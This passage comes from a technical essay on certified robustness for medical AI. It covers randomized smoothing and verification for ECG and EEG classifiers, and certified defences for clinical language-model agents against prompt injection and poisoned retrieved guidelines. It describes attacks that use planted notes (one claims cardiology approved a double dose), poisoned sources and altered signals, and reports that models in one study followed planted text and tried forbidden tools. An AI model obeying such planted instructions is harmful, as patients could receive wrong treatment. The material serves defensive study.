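Using more copies would barely increase the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the 99.9% lower bound on *p* is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This gives a radius of 3.8*σ*, or roughly 0.19 millivolts. To certify 0.71 millivolts at the same noise level, the software would need more than 10⁴⁵ copies.

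The designers could add more noise instead. With a unanimous vote, *σ* would have to be about 0.19 millivolts, which is as large as a typical P wave, the small bump before each heartbeat. Missing P waves are one sign of atrial fibrillation. A network can recover some of the P wave by averaging neighbouring readings, since their noise is independent, but it would have to succeed on almost every copy.

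The numbers in the table shrink because of the shape of the certified set. Cohen and colleagues prove that if nothing is known about *f* except its votes, the set certified by Gaussian smoothing is exactly a ball. In a recording with *d* readings, the largest bound that holds for every reading separately is therefore *R*/√*d*. A ten-second hospital ECG with twelve leads at the same sampling rate contains 60,000 readings, so the same radius would allow a change of less than half a microvolt per reading.

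Cohen and colleagues reply that higher-resolution images also let a classifier tolerate more noise. The same should be true of an ECG. With twice as many readings per second, averaging removes more of the noise, so the designers can raise *σ*, and with it the radius, by a factor of about √2. But the measured size of a slow wave of the same height and duration also grows by a factor of √2, so the attacker doesn't need a taller wave than before.

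The noise must be much weaker for an EEG than for an ECG, because electrodes on the scalp pick up only tens of microvolts from the brain. A four-second window from two pairs of electrodes, sampled 256 times a second, contains 2,048 readings. Noise of 5 microvolts and a bound of 0.99 give a radius of 11.6 microvolts, or about a quarter of a microvolt per reading if the attacker changes them all.

Independent noise protects equally against all kinds of change to the signal. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes methods that use asymmetric noise to certify larger changes in some directions than in others. For the patch, designers could add strong, slowly drifting noise so that the certificate covers larger slow waves. A classifier for atrial fibrillation could probably cope, since it relies mostly on the timing of beats and on P waves. A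 classifier for heart attacks could not, because the drift would hide the level of the tracing just after each spike, which is part of the evidence. Jia and Liao's slow waves imitated heart attacks in most cases, so smoothing would help least where their attack did the most damage.

### Running costs and abstentions

Certifying one small image took 15 seconds on the graphics card Cohen and colleagues used, and certifying one larger photograph took 110 seconds. A network for ECGs can be much smaller than theirs, but the patch produces 8,640 ten-second windows a day, and certifying them all would take about 865 million runs of the classifier per patient. With a 0.1% chance of error for each window, up to nine windows a day could get a certified radius that is too large, though usually by very little.

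Voting without computing a radius is far faster. With 100 noisy copies, predicting a photograph's label took 0.15 seconds. The software compares the counts for the two leading labels and abstains if the difference could easily be due to chance. In the same experiments, it abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The agent's designers could therefore use a few hundred copies for routine monitoring and reserve the full procedure for recordings that would lead the agent to page someone or propose a drug. For each of the other recordings, the hospital would have no certificate, but it would know from earlier tests how often a label comes with a given radius.

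An attacker can exploit the abstentions. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change to the signal slightly smaller than the certified radius can leave two labels nearly tied, and the software then abstains most of the time. The certificate still holds because the label has not changed, but the nurse receives a flag instead of a diagnosis. Designers could prevent this by certifying only a smaller radius, within which one label keeps a clear lead.

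Stronger noise also makes the classifier less accurate. On a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 67% correctly with the weakest noise they report, and could certify 49% as both correct and stable at a radius of 0.5. With noise four times as strong, it labelled only 44% correctly. It could then certify stability at a radius of 3, but only for 12% of the photographs.

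Rounding can also undermine the proof, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and computers store numbers to a limited precision. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) presents a simple classifier for which the usual calculation produces wrong certificates, and proposes a corrected procedure. A medical device with a certificate should use a procedure of this kind, since otherwise the proof applies only to an idealised version of its software.

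### Two attempts to adapt smoothing to time series

Making the votes more consistent increases the radius. If the winning class's share of votes rises from 90% to 95%, the radius grows from 1.28*σ* to 1.64*σ*. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) achieved this by combining several separately trained networks, which multiplies the computation needed for training. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) achieved a similar effect with a single network.

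The network is trained on noisy recordings in which a random selection of readings is set to zero. Certification uses *m* fixed selections, called masks. Each noisy copy passes through the network once per mask, and the average of the *m* outputs counts as one vote. Averaging helps because the network's mistakes differ somewhat from mask to mask. If the correlation between its outputs under two masks is *ζ*, averaging reduces the variance to (1 + *ζ*(*m* − 1))/*m* of its original value. With a correlation of 0.5, five masks reduce the variance to 60%, and no number of masks can reduce it below 50%.

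Dong and colleagues had found that plain smoothing often did only modestly on time series. On a large public collection of such data, the method clearly improved on single networks for two of the three designs they tested, and it matched or beat ensembles of separately trained networks. It reduces the computation needed for training, but certification with *m* masks and *n* noisy copies takes *m* × *n* runs, so five masks would raise the patch's daily total from 865 million runs to over four billion. The ceiling for a unanimous vote also does not change.

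Dong and colleagues calculate the radius with a formula that is older than Cohen's and gives a smaller radius for the same votes. Cohen's formula would enlarge their certificates without a tradeoff. It would also allow masks that change from run to run, because Cohen's theorem covers classifiers that behave randomly.

Another problem with smoothing is its measure of distance. If an ECG arrives a few thousandths of a second late, a cardiologist sees the same heartbeat, but the steep spikes no longer line up and the overall difference is large. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, therefore use dynamic time warping, which lets readings slide by a few positions to find the best match before it measures the difference. They convert an ordinary smoothing radius *r* into a warping radius *e*:

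*e* = 0 if *r* ≤ *S*, and *e* = √(*M*² + *r*² − *S*²) − *M* otherwise.

*S* and *M* summarize how far each reading lies from the highest or lowest value within the permitted slide. *M* is the largest of these distances, and *S* is the square root of the sum of their squares. *S* is small for a flat signal and large for a spiky one.

In a typical ECG heartbeat, the voltage rises by about 1 millivolt within 15 readings and falls as fast, so a slide of even one position changes about 30 readings per beat by about 0.07 millivolts each. Over ten beats, *S* comes to roughly 1.2 millivolts. The smoothing radius in the example can't exceed 0.19, so the warping radius would be zero.

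A more general limitation is that the new certificate covers only changes that the old one already covered, because the proof shows that every signal within the warping radius is also within the ordinary one. In tests on anomaly detectors, Liu and colleagues still report F1 scores (a combined measure of missed events and false alarms) up to 18.7% better than those of an ordinary smoothed detector under attacks that warp time. That improvement must come from something else in their design, perhaps using percentiles of the detector's scores instead of averages, or the step that removes noise before scoring.

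### Calculating how far the output can move

The simplest calculation uses a Lipschitz constant, a number *L* such that the output scores never move by more than *L* times the change in the input:

‖*m*(*x* + *δ*) − *m*(*x*)‖ ≤ *L*‖*δ*‖,

where *m*(*x*) is the list of scores, one for each label. The label changes only if another score overtakes the leading one. Let the margin be the gap between the top two scores. A change of size *ε* can narrow that gap by at most √2*Lε*, so the label is safe as long as

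*ε* < margin / (√2*L*).

This takes one run of the network and no random copies, and the certificate can be wrong only through rounding error. However, a good *L* is hard to find. Designers usually work out the largest amplification each layer can cause and multiply the results. The product is a valid upper bound, but a real network would reach it only if a single change received the maximum amplification in every layer. Suppose four layers can each triple a change, the margin is 2, and the whole network amplifies a change at most fivefold. The product, 81, gives a radius of 0.017, while the true constant, 5, would give 0.28. Cohen and colleagues note that such bounds tend to be very loose on networks complex enough for hard tasks.

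The comparison with the margin is essential. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, considers a check that omits it and confirms only that the output has moved by no more than *Lε*. If *L* is correct, every network passes this check, including one that an attacker can easily fool. On EEG classifiers, the check still passed while attacks reduced their accuracy.

Bound propagation lets each reading move up or down by up to *δ* and works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the first layer could take. It then uses those ranges to do the same for the second layer, and so on to the output scores. If the lowest possible score for "atrial fibrillation" is above the highest possible score for "normal", no change within the limits can turn the first label into the second. All the readings may move by *δ* at once, so a proof for *δ* = 0.1 millivolts would cover the tenth-of-a-second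 shift that was far outside the smoothing certificate.

The ranges are usually too wide, though. Suppose two neurons both copy the same input, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a method that uses only the two ranges gives a range of −2 to 2. The excess grows from layer to layer until the ranges for the two labels overlap. The result is then inconclusive, because an attack may exist or the bounds may be too loose.

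Star sets avoid some of this excess by recording how values depend on each other. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, describe the possible inputs as

*x* = *c* + *α*₁*v*₁ + … + *α*ₘ*v*ₘ, with linear limits on the *α*s,

where *c* is the original recording and each *v* is a direction in which it can change. In the example with two neurons, both now have the value *α*₁, and subtracting one from the other gives exactly 0. Layers that only add and multiply by fixed weights can be handled without any excess. The approximation enters with the activation functions, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a neuron's value could be on either side of zero, an exact method has to treat the two cases separately, and the number of cases can double with every such neuron. The approximate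 method covers both with a single, slightly larger set.

### Results on real recordings

The best evidence on biosignals comes from networks built to be easy to verify. In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023) remove as many connections as they can from a trained network without changing its labels on a set of validation recordings. Having fewer connections makes the verification bounds tighter. They tested the method on ECGs from 14 patients with arrhythmias and EEGs from 23 patients with epilepsy, training a separate network for each patient.

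A verification tool could prove stability for up to 34 times as many ECG recordings as with the original networks, while average accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.0%. For EEGs, it could prove stability for up to 24 times as many, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%. Such multiples can make a real improvement look larger than it is when the starting share is close to zero. In one of the paper's tests on handwritten digits, the verified share rose from 1% to 32%, leaving about two-thirds of the digits without a proof.

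The same paper includes a test that shows whether certification fails because the bounds are loose or because the network is weak. An exact tool checked 1,800 combinations of an image and a wrong label on a small digit classifier, with a limit of ten minutes for each. It proved the original network safe in 41 cases and ran out of time in 954. It proved the sparser network safe in 1,237 cases and ran out of time in 288. In 269 of those 1,237 cases, the original network had a real weakness that the sparser one did not, so removing connections had made the network more robust as well as easier to check.

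These networks are very small. The ECG version takes 320 numbers as input, less than a second of signal, and has one convolutional layer with three filters followed by a layer of 40 neurons. The network that Han and colleagues attacked had 13 layers and took recordings of up to a minute. The exact tool timed out in over three-quarters of cases with larger digit classifiers.

For the patch, designers might want a small network on the device and a larger one on the server. In *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025) prove a different property for such pairs: throughout a set of altered recordings, one network is right whenever the other is. They calculate the smallest possible difference between the two networks' margins for the same input. If this minimum is positive, the first network favours the correct label at least as strongly as the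 second everywhere in the set. Analysing both networks together gives much tighter bounds than analysing each alone, shrinking the range of possible differences by 84% for pruned digit classifiers at the larger perturbation.

With this method a hospital could check that compression has not introduced new weaknesses. On the ECGs, it proved that the full network was right wherever a pruned or low-precision copy was right more often than it proved that the copy was right wherever the full network was. The second proof is more useful for a device that runs the copy, and small networks trained to imitate the full one did better on it. In every case the number of proofs fell as the permitted changes grew. The proofs only compare the two networks, so an attack that fools the full network may fool the compact one too.

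The star-set method quickly becomes slow as signals get longer. Pal and colleagues tested it on sensor data from a battery and a jet engine, not on biosignals. The battery network read 30 time steps of five measurements, or 150 numbers, whereas a ten-second ECG has 5,000. When only the last value of one measurement could change, a check took 0.7 seconds on average. When all 150 numbers could change, it took between 36 and 92 seconds for changes of 1 to 5%, and the network passed every check at 1% but none at 2.5%. They left out the equivalent test for the engine, which had 17 measurements, because it took too long.

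*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version of the tool that Pal's team extended. This version handles signals of varying length and many more kinds of network, but not yet networks with attention layers, the main component of transformers. If the patch used a transformer to label rhythms, its designers would need another method.

The new version also has a probabilistic mode for networks too large to analyze exactly. It runs the network on sampled inputs and uses conformal calibration to build a set that contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs, with 99.9% confidence. The tool checked three properties of an object detector this way in about two minutes each. Like other calibrated guarantees, this one may fail when an attacker chooses the input. Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but only to estimate the vote, and its guarantee covers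 every change within the radius.

### Filters and training methods without a certificate

ECG software already uses a band-pass filter to remove frequencies outside a chosen range, often about 0.5 to 40 cycles per second for rhythm monitoring. This reduces interference from muscles and power lines, but an attacker who knows the range can keep a perturbation inside it. A bump lasting a tenth of a second passes through almost unchanged, as does the heartbeat.

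In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) compared several defences against the smooth kind of perturbation that Han and colleagues introduced, using PTB-XL, a large public collection of ECGs. They again measured performance by F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Defence | Unaltered recordings | Under smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing (each reading becomes the median of its neighbours) | 0.796 | 0.541 |
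| CardioDefense, a denoiser | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Training on smoothly perturbed examples | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Median smoothing made almost no difference, and the denoiser did worse than no defence. According to Jia and Liao, this is because a denoiser that has no information about heartbeats preserves smooth changes as if they were part of the signal.

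Jia and Liao's own method, CPR (Causal Physiological Representation Learning), uses a mask that marks the waves of each heartbeat. One part of the network learns to represent the signal inside the mask and another part represents the background. Only the first should affect the diagnosis. During training, they swap backgrounds between recordings and penalise the network if its representation of the heartbeat changes. The trained network runs only once per recording, whereas randomized smoothing needs many runs, which Jia and Liao argue makes it too slow for real-time monitoring. Their objection is fair if a certified radius is computed for every window, but weaker if the filter only takes a vote among 100 noisy copies.

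CPR has no certificate and no certified radius, although the abstract describes it as matching "the certified robustness of Randomized Smoothing". The match is between the two methods' average scores under one kind of attack, and both scores varied by several hundredths between runs. A stronger attack might lower CPR's score to any level, whereas a smoothed classifier's accuracy cannot fall below its certified accuracy for changes within the radius, except for the small chance of error.

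An appendix offers a proof that the heartbeat part of the network is unaffected by changes outside the mask. The proof assumes a linear network at its ideal optimum, and one step looks mistaken. Leaving the background out of the reconstruction error doesn't stop the network from using the background to reconstruct the heartbeat, so the corresponding weights need not fall to zero. Even a correct proof would not cover changes to the heartbeat itself, which an attacker would most want to make.

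Training on perturbed examples scored highest, but the test used the same type of attack as the training. Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid generating attacks during training. A ReLU network behaves like a linear function near any given recording, so they can calculate how much small changes could shift the score for the correct label, relative to the score itself. They add this ratio to the loss that training minimises. The calculation resembles a Lipschitz certificate, but it holds only if the change is too small to switch any neuron on or off. Ma and Liang therefore measured robustness by attacking the network, and found that robustness improved substantially on two ECG collections with little drop in accuracy.

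A certified filter can still include any of these steps, provided the designers put them in the right place. If the software adds the random noise to the raw recording and then cleans each noisy copy, the cleaning is part of the classifier *f*, and the radius applies to the raw recording. Liu and colleagues place their denoiser after the noise for this reason. If the software cleans the recording first, the radius *R* applies to the cleaned recording, and the designers have to convert it. This is easy for a band-pass filter. If the filter amplifies no frequency by more than a factor *G*, it can't enlarge a change by more than *G*, so the radius for the raw recording is at least *R*/*G*. A step that rescales each recording to a standard height has no such fixed factor, because it amplifies faint recordings more than strong ones.

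## What can be guaranteed about clinical text?

A word can't change by a tiny amount the way a voltage can, so certificates for text count edits. Designers might allow for three replaced words, one inserted block of up to 20 tokens (the words or parts of words that language models read), or one corrupted document among the ten that a search returns.

The number of words changed doesn't measure how much an edit matters. "No history of bleeding" and "history of bleeding" differ by one word, but an agent considering a blood thinner should treat them very differently. Replacing "hypertension" with "high blood pressure" changes more words and should make no difference. A small perturbation of an ECG doesn't change the correct diagnosis, so the label should stay the same. But a filter for notes that gave the same result under every one-word edit would have to treat "no history of bleeding" and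 "history of bleeding" alike.

Measuring the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrieval systems use to represent a text's meaning, only partly helps detect changes in meaning. Koomullil took 209 short general-knowledge questions and had a language model write paraphrases that kept each question's meaning and edits that changed it. A good measure would place every paraphrase closer to the original than any of the altered versions. This was true for only 30% of the questions with one commercial embedding model and 20% with an open one, because a thorough rewording often moved the embedding further than a short negation did. Rewording also changed the ten best search results in more than 80% of cases. For whole paragraphs the ordering was right at least 98% of the time, so embedding distance may suit long notes better than a patient's brief messages, although the test included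 no clinical text.

### Erasing what the attacker added

Erase-and-check, the filter that deletes parts of a prompt and flags it if any shortened version looks harmful, avoids the problem of meaning by assuming that the attacker only adds text. The work it takes depends on where the additions can go. If the agent receives a 500-token note and the attacker may have inserted one block of up to 20 tokens, the filter has to try every block of every length from 1 to 20. A block of length *L* can start in 501 − *L* places, so the number of shortened versions is

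500 + 499 + … + 481 = 9,810.

| Where up to 20 tokens may have been added | Shortened versions of a 500-token note |
|---|---|
| At the end | 20 |
| In one block, anywhere | 9,810 |
| Scattered, anywhere | About 3 × 10³⁵ |

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* reports that a small classifier, trained for the task, took 0.3 seconds per prompt to check for a single block of up to 30 adversarial tokens, but 28 seconds to check for six scattered ones. The test prompts were short requests, and a clinical note would take longer.

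Erase-and-check is certified to flag harmful prompts with additions at least as often as its classifier flags the originals. The small classifier flagged all 120 harmful prompts in its test set, so erase-and-check flags all 120 whatever the attacker adds within the limit. With Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, as the classifier, the guaranteed rate was 92%.

Each shortened version also adds another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless text in 10,000, and its errors were independent, more than 60% of harmless 500-token notes would trigger at least one false alarm. In practice the errors overlap heavily, and training on shortened versions of safe prompts kept the small classifier's false alarms below 2%. Llama 2 had no such training and did worse as the number of versions grew. In one test, checking a random 30% of the versions still caught over 90%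 of attacked prompts, but a filter that skips versions has no certificate.

A more basic limitation for clinical records is that the certificate covers only text that was harmful before the attacker added anything. This suits a chatbot whose user asks for something dangerous and appends nonsense to confuse the safety check. In the home patient's record, the original note is harmless and the added passage is dangerous, perhaps a sentence claiming that cardiology has approved a double dose. Deleting that sentence leaves the harmless note, which the classifier rightly passes. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the classifier will recognise the sentence in the other versions. It helps only if the classifier already recognises the planted passage, because the attacker then can't disguise it by adding up to 20 more tokens.

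The certificate also does not cover additions that make harmless text look harmful. The paper argues that users have no motive to get their own prompts rejected, but an attacker who wants to overwhelm a nurse with false flags has a motive to make such additions.

### Smoothing with missing or substituted words

Randomized smoothing can also be adapted to text, with deleted words in place of added noise. The software makes many copies of a note, deletes each word in each copy with probability *q*, and takes the majority label. Suppose a label wins a share *p* of the votes on the original note and an attacker inserts *k* words. In a share *q*ᵏ of the copies, all *k* inserted words disappear, and what is left follows the same distribution as copies of the original. The label therefore keeps at least *p* × *q*ᵏ of the votes, and it still wins if

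*p* × *q*ᵏ > ½.

With *p* = 0.99 and 95% of words deleted, the certificate covers up to 13 inserted words. To cover 20, the software would have to delete about 96.6% of the words, leaving roughly 17 words of a 500-word note. A classifier could probably still identify a note about the heart from those words, but they would rarely include both a drug and its dose.

A similar argument covers words that the attacker removes. The label keeps at least 1 − (1 − *p*)/*q*ᵏ of the votes, so at the same settings it does not change if the attacker removes up to 76 words. However, the dropped "no" is already missing from 95% of the copies, so including it in the note can shift the vote by at most five percentage points. The filter would therefore be nearly useless for any decision that depends on a negation, even though the certificate would be valid.

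Smoothing by substitution randomly replaces words with others from a list. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* mentions an earlier method of certifying a classifier against swaps between predefined synonyms. If "doctor" and "physician" belong to the same group, and the software replaces either with a random member of that group, the noisy copies have the same distribution whichever word the note contained. Designers could get the same guarantee without noise by converting every member of a group to one standard term. With either method, stability is a sensible goal only if the grouped words really are synonyms. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine is an antihistamine, so if a list grouped them because their names look alike, the software would be certified to give the same result for both drugs, which would be dangerous.

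### One vote for each guideline

For retrieved documents, designers can measure an attack by the number of corrupted sources, without limiting what each one contains. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, in which the language model reads each retrieved passage separately and software combines the answers. A poisoned passage can then corrupt only the individual answer based on that passage.

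Suppose the home patient's agent checks whether a drug suits people with her condition and retrieves ten guidelines, one of them poisoned. Of the nine clean guidelines, seven lead to "yes" and two to "no". The poisoned one can add at most one "no" vote, making the result 7 to 3. In general, the answer is safe if its lead among the clean sources is larger than the number of poisoned sources. If the clean guidelines had split 5 to 4, one poisoned vote could force a tie.

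More poisoned sources also push clean ones out of the top ten. In the example, "yes" still wins 6 to 4 in the worst case with two poisoned sources, but three could force a 5 to 5 tie, so "yes" is no longer guaranteed.

Xiang and colleagues calculate the guarantee from clean passages, but a hospital using the system sees ten votes without knowing which of them is bad. Replacing one source with another changes the lead by at most two votes. An observed lead of more than two votes therefore rules out the possibility that a single bad source decided the answer, so the hospital could rely on a vote of 7 to 3 but not 6 to 4.

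Open questions are harder because two correct answers may use different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer and keeps those that enough answers share. The model then writes a reply from these keywords without seeing the passages again. At the default settings with ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two. One poisoned passage can't add a word that no clean answer contains, but it can push a word found in only one clean answer over the threshold. To certify a reply, the software has the model answer with every combination of these borderline words. If there are more than about 15 of them, it doesn't certify the reply.

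Xiang and colleagues tested this on general-knowledge questions, 100 from each collection, with ten web passages per question. On multiple-choice questions, two small models answered 78% and 81% correctly without an attack. For 69% and 71% of the questions, the answer was guaranteed to stay correct whatever one poisoned passage contained. For short free-text answers, the guaranteed share was only 26 to 38%. In actual attacks, the attacker's chosen answer appeared at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 97% for an undefended system. Responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably extract the right answer from more passages, which would raise the guaranteed share.

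Unlike filters that look for suspicious text, voting also works against omissions. If someone deletes the bleeding warning from one guideline, the other nine still contain it. But voting can also suppress a true warning that appears in only one source, such as a newly discovered drug interaction. The sources must also be independent, because a compromised repository that supplies all ten passages can corrupt every vote. Voting can't protect the patient's allergy list, because there is only one. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, whereas a treatment decision usually combines a guideline with facts from the record.

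Reading every passage separately also takes many runs of the model. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by combining the passages first. It forms every group of, say, three passages out of ten, computes an embedding for each group, and finds the smallest region that contains more than half of the embeddings. It then passes on a weighted average from the group at the centre. The method needs a majority of groups to be clean. With one poisoned passage, 84 of the 120 groups are clean, but with two, only 56 are, which is less than half.

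Tan and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1% and an accuracy of 71% on one set of questions when a fifth of the passages were poisoned. Their theorem limits how far an attacker can move the combined embedding. This is a weaker guarantee than Xiang's because it doesn't limit the model's answer, and Koomullil's results on negation suggest that even a small move could reverse the meaning. Tan and colleagues also assume that clean and poisoned embeddings lie apart when they argue that the centre stays with the clean passages, although they say elsewhere in the paper that they do not assume strict separation.

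### Keeping instructions and data apart

Voting limits how many answers a poisoned passage can affect, but a model that reads the passage may still follow instructions in it. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training can never guarantee that a model will ignore such instructions, because an attacker can imitate any marker meant to separate instructions from data. They compare this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The reliable fix was to send commands and user data to the database through separate channels.

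Bhattarai and Vu's theorem adds little to the argument, since it shows only that a forged instruction works with some probability above zero, and its proof is a sketch. Their design doesn't depend on the theorem, though. Software outside the model labels each input with its origin, the model proposes actions from a fixed list, and a conventional program allows or denies them. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that an attack could still lead the model to propose something unsafe or cause harm through an action that the rules permit.

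CaMeL, a design from 2025, applies this separation to the agent's plan. According to *Why Trust Your Agent?*, it derives the sequence of steps from the trusted user's request alone, so retrieved content cannot change it. It also attaches permissions to each piece of data to block unauthorised transfers. For the patient at home, a nurse's standing request might become a short program: get the rhythm label, get the medication list, and page the nurse if the label is "atrial fibrillation" and the list contains no blood thinner. A message that says "cancel the page" could supply data to a step but couldn't add one. A medication list falsified to include a blood thinner would still stop the page, because the program would run as planned on false data. On AgentDojo, a general benchmark for agents, CaMeL solved most tasks with provable security, but with some loss of usefulness.

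Tracking provenance becomes harder once the model summarizes. Zheng, Chua and colleagues write in *From Guardrails to Compilers* that when a model condenses several records into one claim, an auditor must still be able to trace the claim to each of them. Otherwise a line from an untrusted message could appear as the agent's own finding. They propose software for clinical agents that keeps these links and checks every step against medical rules. In their example, an agent proposes the cancer drug cetuximab for a patient whose tumour has a mutation that rules it out, and the software replaces the recommendation with a warning and logs the event. Clinicians could override the softer rules if they signed and gave a reason.

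Zheng and colleagues have not built the system, which would turn only the clear-cut parts of guidelines into hard rules. Such rules are valuable because no wording in a note can override them. But they depend on correct facts about the patient, so they would not catch a forged mutation report.

### Requiring evidence before an action

An agent can resist every injected command and still do harm by acting on a false premise, for instance that a kidney test is recent. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) addresses this with "evidence-carrying agents". For each type of action, a schema lists the conditions that must hold. Separate, narrow programs check each condition against the original screen, document or web page and issue a certificate for it. The model's own statements don't count as evidence. A final program allows the action if every condition has an acceptable certificate,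 and otherwise blocks it or asks the user.

The paper limits the chance that unsupported text from the model gets an action approved:

P(wrongly allowed) ≤ *δ*(schema) + *δ*(implementation) + sum of *ε*ₚ.

The first term is the chance that the schema omits a condition that matters. The second is the chance that a software flaw lets the action bypass the gate. Each *ε*ₚ is the chance that a checking program confirms a condition *p* that has no valid support, and the sum runs over all such conditions. Suppose an order for a blood thinner has only one required condition that is false, adequate kidney function, and the checker wrongly confirms it 1% of the time. If the schema has a 2% chance of being incomplete and the gate has a 0.1% chance of failing, the limit is 3.1%, most of which comes from the incomplete schema.

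Across 12 software tools, the first schemas contained only 46% of the necessary conditions. A repair procedure that ended with an expert's approval raised this to 100%. These tools did general computer work, and prescribing a drug is likely to involve more conditions, with more exceptions.

Zhang and colleagues observed no unsafe actions in 200 complete tasks or in another 120 in a web browser, results that are statistically compatible with true rates of up to 2.7% and 4.3%. When they attacked the checking programs directly, 15% of attempts got past the gate. After four repairs, none of 1,700 attempts did, but undoing a single repair let some attacks succeed every time. The formula is therefore only as reliable as the measured error rates, which a new kind of attack could raise.

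### Proofs about an answer

Koomullil's proof-carrying certificates apply a similar idea to the text of an answer. One language model splits the answer into separate claims and gives each a weight. Another judges whether the retrieved documents support or contradict each claim. A small program, whose rules a proof checker has verified, then adds up the weights. It releases the answer only if the supported claims make up enough of the total weight and the contradicted claims' share stays within a limit.

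Koomullil gives a more detailed version of the example in which a drug label contradicts a claim about the patient's kidneys. The patient is 62 and has atrial fibrillation, and the system recommends apixaban, a blood thinner. Claims with 92% of the weight have support. The kidney claim, which has the other 8%, does not, because the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is 22 millilitres per minute and the label in the example requires at least 25 for the standard dose. Since 8% exceeds the limit of 5%, the program withholds the full answer. A separate rule blocks the order because the clearance is below 25. Koomullil chose the numbers as placeholders for illustration, and they are not measurements or dosing advice.

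Weighting the claims can also let a false one through. If the kidney claim in the example had carried 4% of the weight, the program would have released the full answer, including the false claim. Setting the limit to zero would prevent this. As a fallback, the program can drop the contradicted claim and release the other eleven. Koomullil's corrected answer warns that the standard dose is outside the label and advises a consultation, but dropping a claim can't produce a warning. Dropping the kidney claim would leave a recommendation that no longer mentions the kidneys, and the patient's safety would depend on the rule that blocks the order.

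Koomullil measured how often such a certificate blocks good answers, but on general-knowledge questions, not clinical ones. The test included 264 answers with a planted contradiction and 203 unaltered answers.

| Check | Contradictions caught | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate, at least 50% of the weight supported | 100% | 6.4% |
| Certificate, at least 90% supported (the registered setting) | 100% | 22.7% |
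| Contradiction check alone | 97.7% | 4.4% |

The simple contradiction check did almost as well as the full certificate, so most of the benefit seems to come from the language model that spots contradictions. The test was favourable because it kept a planted contradiction only if most of a panel of three models recognised it, and one of them, GPT-5, also judged contradictions for the certificate. In a hospital, the judging model would have to read the retrieved documents too, and a poisoned document could contain text meant to sway its judgement.

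### A hospital workflow before and after a redesign

*Why Trust Your Agent?* tests several of these design principles together in a medical application that writes reports on hospital visits, including those for Covid-19. In the original version, one agent had every tool, and the application assembled its prompts from data held on the user's device. The redesign divided the work among four agents, gave each only the data and tools it needed, and assembled the prompts on the server. It also screened each request for text resembling known injections. The study used invented patient records, five small commercial models and three attack routes, with 20 scenarios for each route.

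| Route | Attacks that succeeded, original | Attacks that succeeded, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Text planted in a knowledge base of X-rays | 31% | 10% |
| Text planted in the free-text fields of the record | 42% | 25% |
| Request altered on the user's device | 59% | Route removed, so not tested |

The redesign cut the success rate from 21.7% to 2.5% for attacks that required more than writing a report: extracting data, misusing a tool or replacing the whole report. No patient record leaked. In six trials the model still followed the planted text and tried to call a forbidden tool, but a fixed list of permitted tools blocked the call.

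Attacks on the diagnosis made up 32 of the 35 attacks that still succeeded after the redesign. Those planted in free-text fields worked 76.7% of the time before the redesign and 73.3% after it. Two scenarios that imitated a physician's note and dictated a probability of Covid-19 succeeded against all five models in both versions. The screening step rejected only two of the 20 free-text scenarios, both crude commands to override earlier instructions. Restricting permissions could not help against these attacks, because an agent that writes a medical report is supposed to use what physicians write.

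The study has weaknesses that make its exact rates uncertain. One person devised the attacks, built the screening step and scored the results. The same person sorted the attacks by goal only after seeing which had worked. Each scenario ran once per model and version. In 31 of the 43 trials where the redesign stopped a previously successful attack, it is unclear which measure stopped it. Without an attack, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5% with the redesign, although a typical report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer.

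*Why Trust Your Agent?* proposes an untested remedy for the attacks that remained. The application already runs a separate image classifier that estimates the probability of Covid-19 from the X-ray. Software could write that number into the report after the language model has finished, so that no planted note could alter it, and flag any sentence that contradicts it. Similarly, the home patient's agent could send the nurse her rhythm label exactly as the ECG classifier produced it, alongside the language model's conclusions from the notes.

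## How can one body signal expose a forgery in another?

Sending the nurse the ECG classifier's label unedited protects the label from planted text, but not from tampering with the ECG. The wristband also measures the heart, and if it disagrees with the patch about something they both measure, either one of them is wrong or the heart is doing something unusual.

Each heartbeat starts with electrical activity, and its tallest spike in the ECG is the R wave. The muscle then contracts, pressure builds in the left ventricle until the aortic valve opens, and a pulse wave travels along the arteries. A pressure sensor in an artery and the light sensor in the wristband both register the wave after a short delay. *On the use of fractional calculus to improve the pulse arrival time* gives 30 to 40 milliseconds as the healthy range for the earliest part of this delay, from the electrical signal to the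 first rise in pressure inside the ventricle. The pulse usually reaches the wrist a few tenths of a second after the R wave. This total delay, the pulse arrival time, has two parts:

pulse arrival time = pre-ejection period + pulse transit time.

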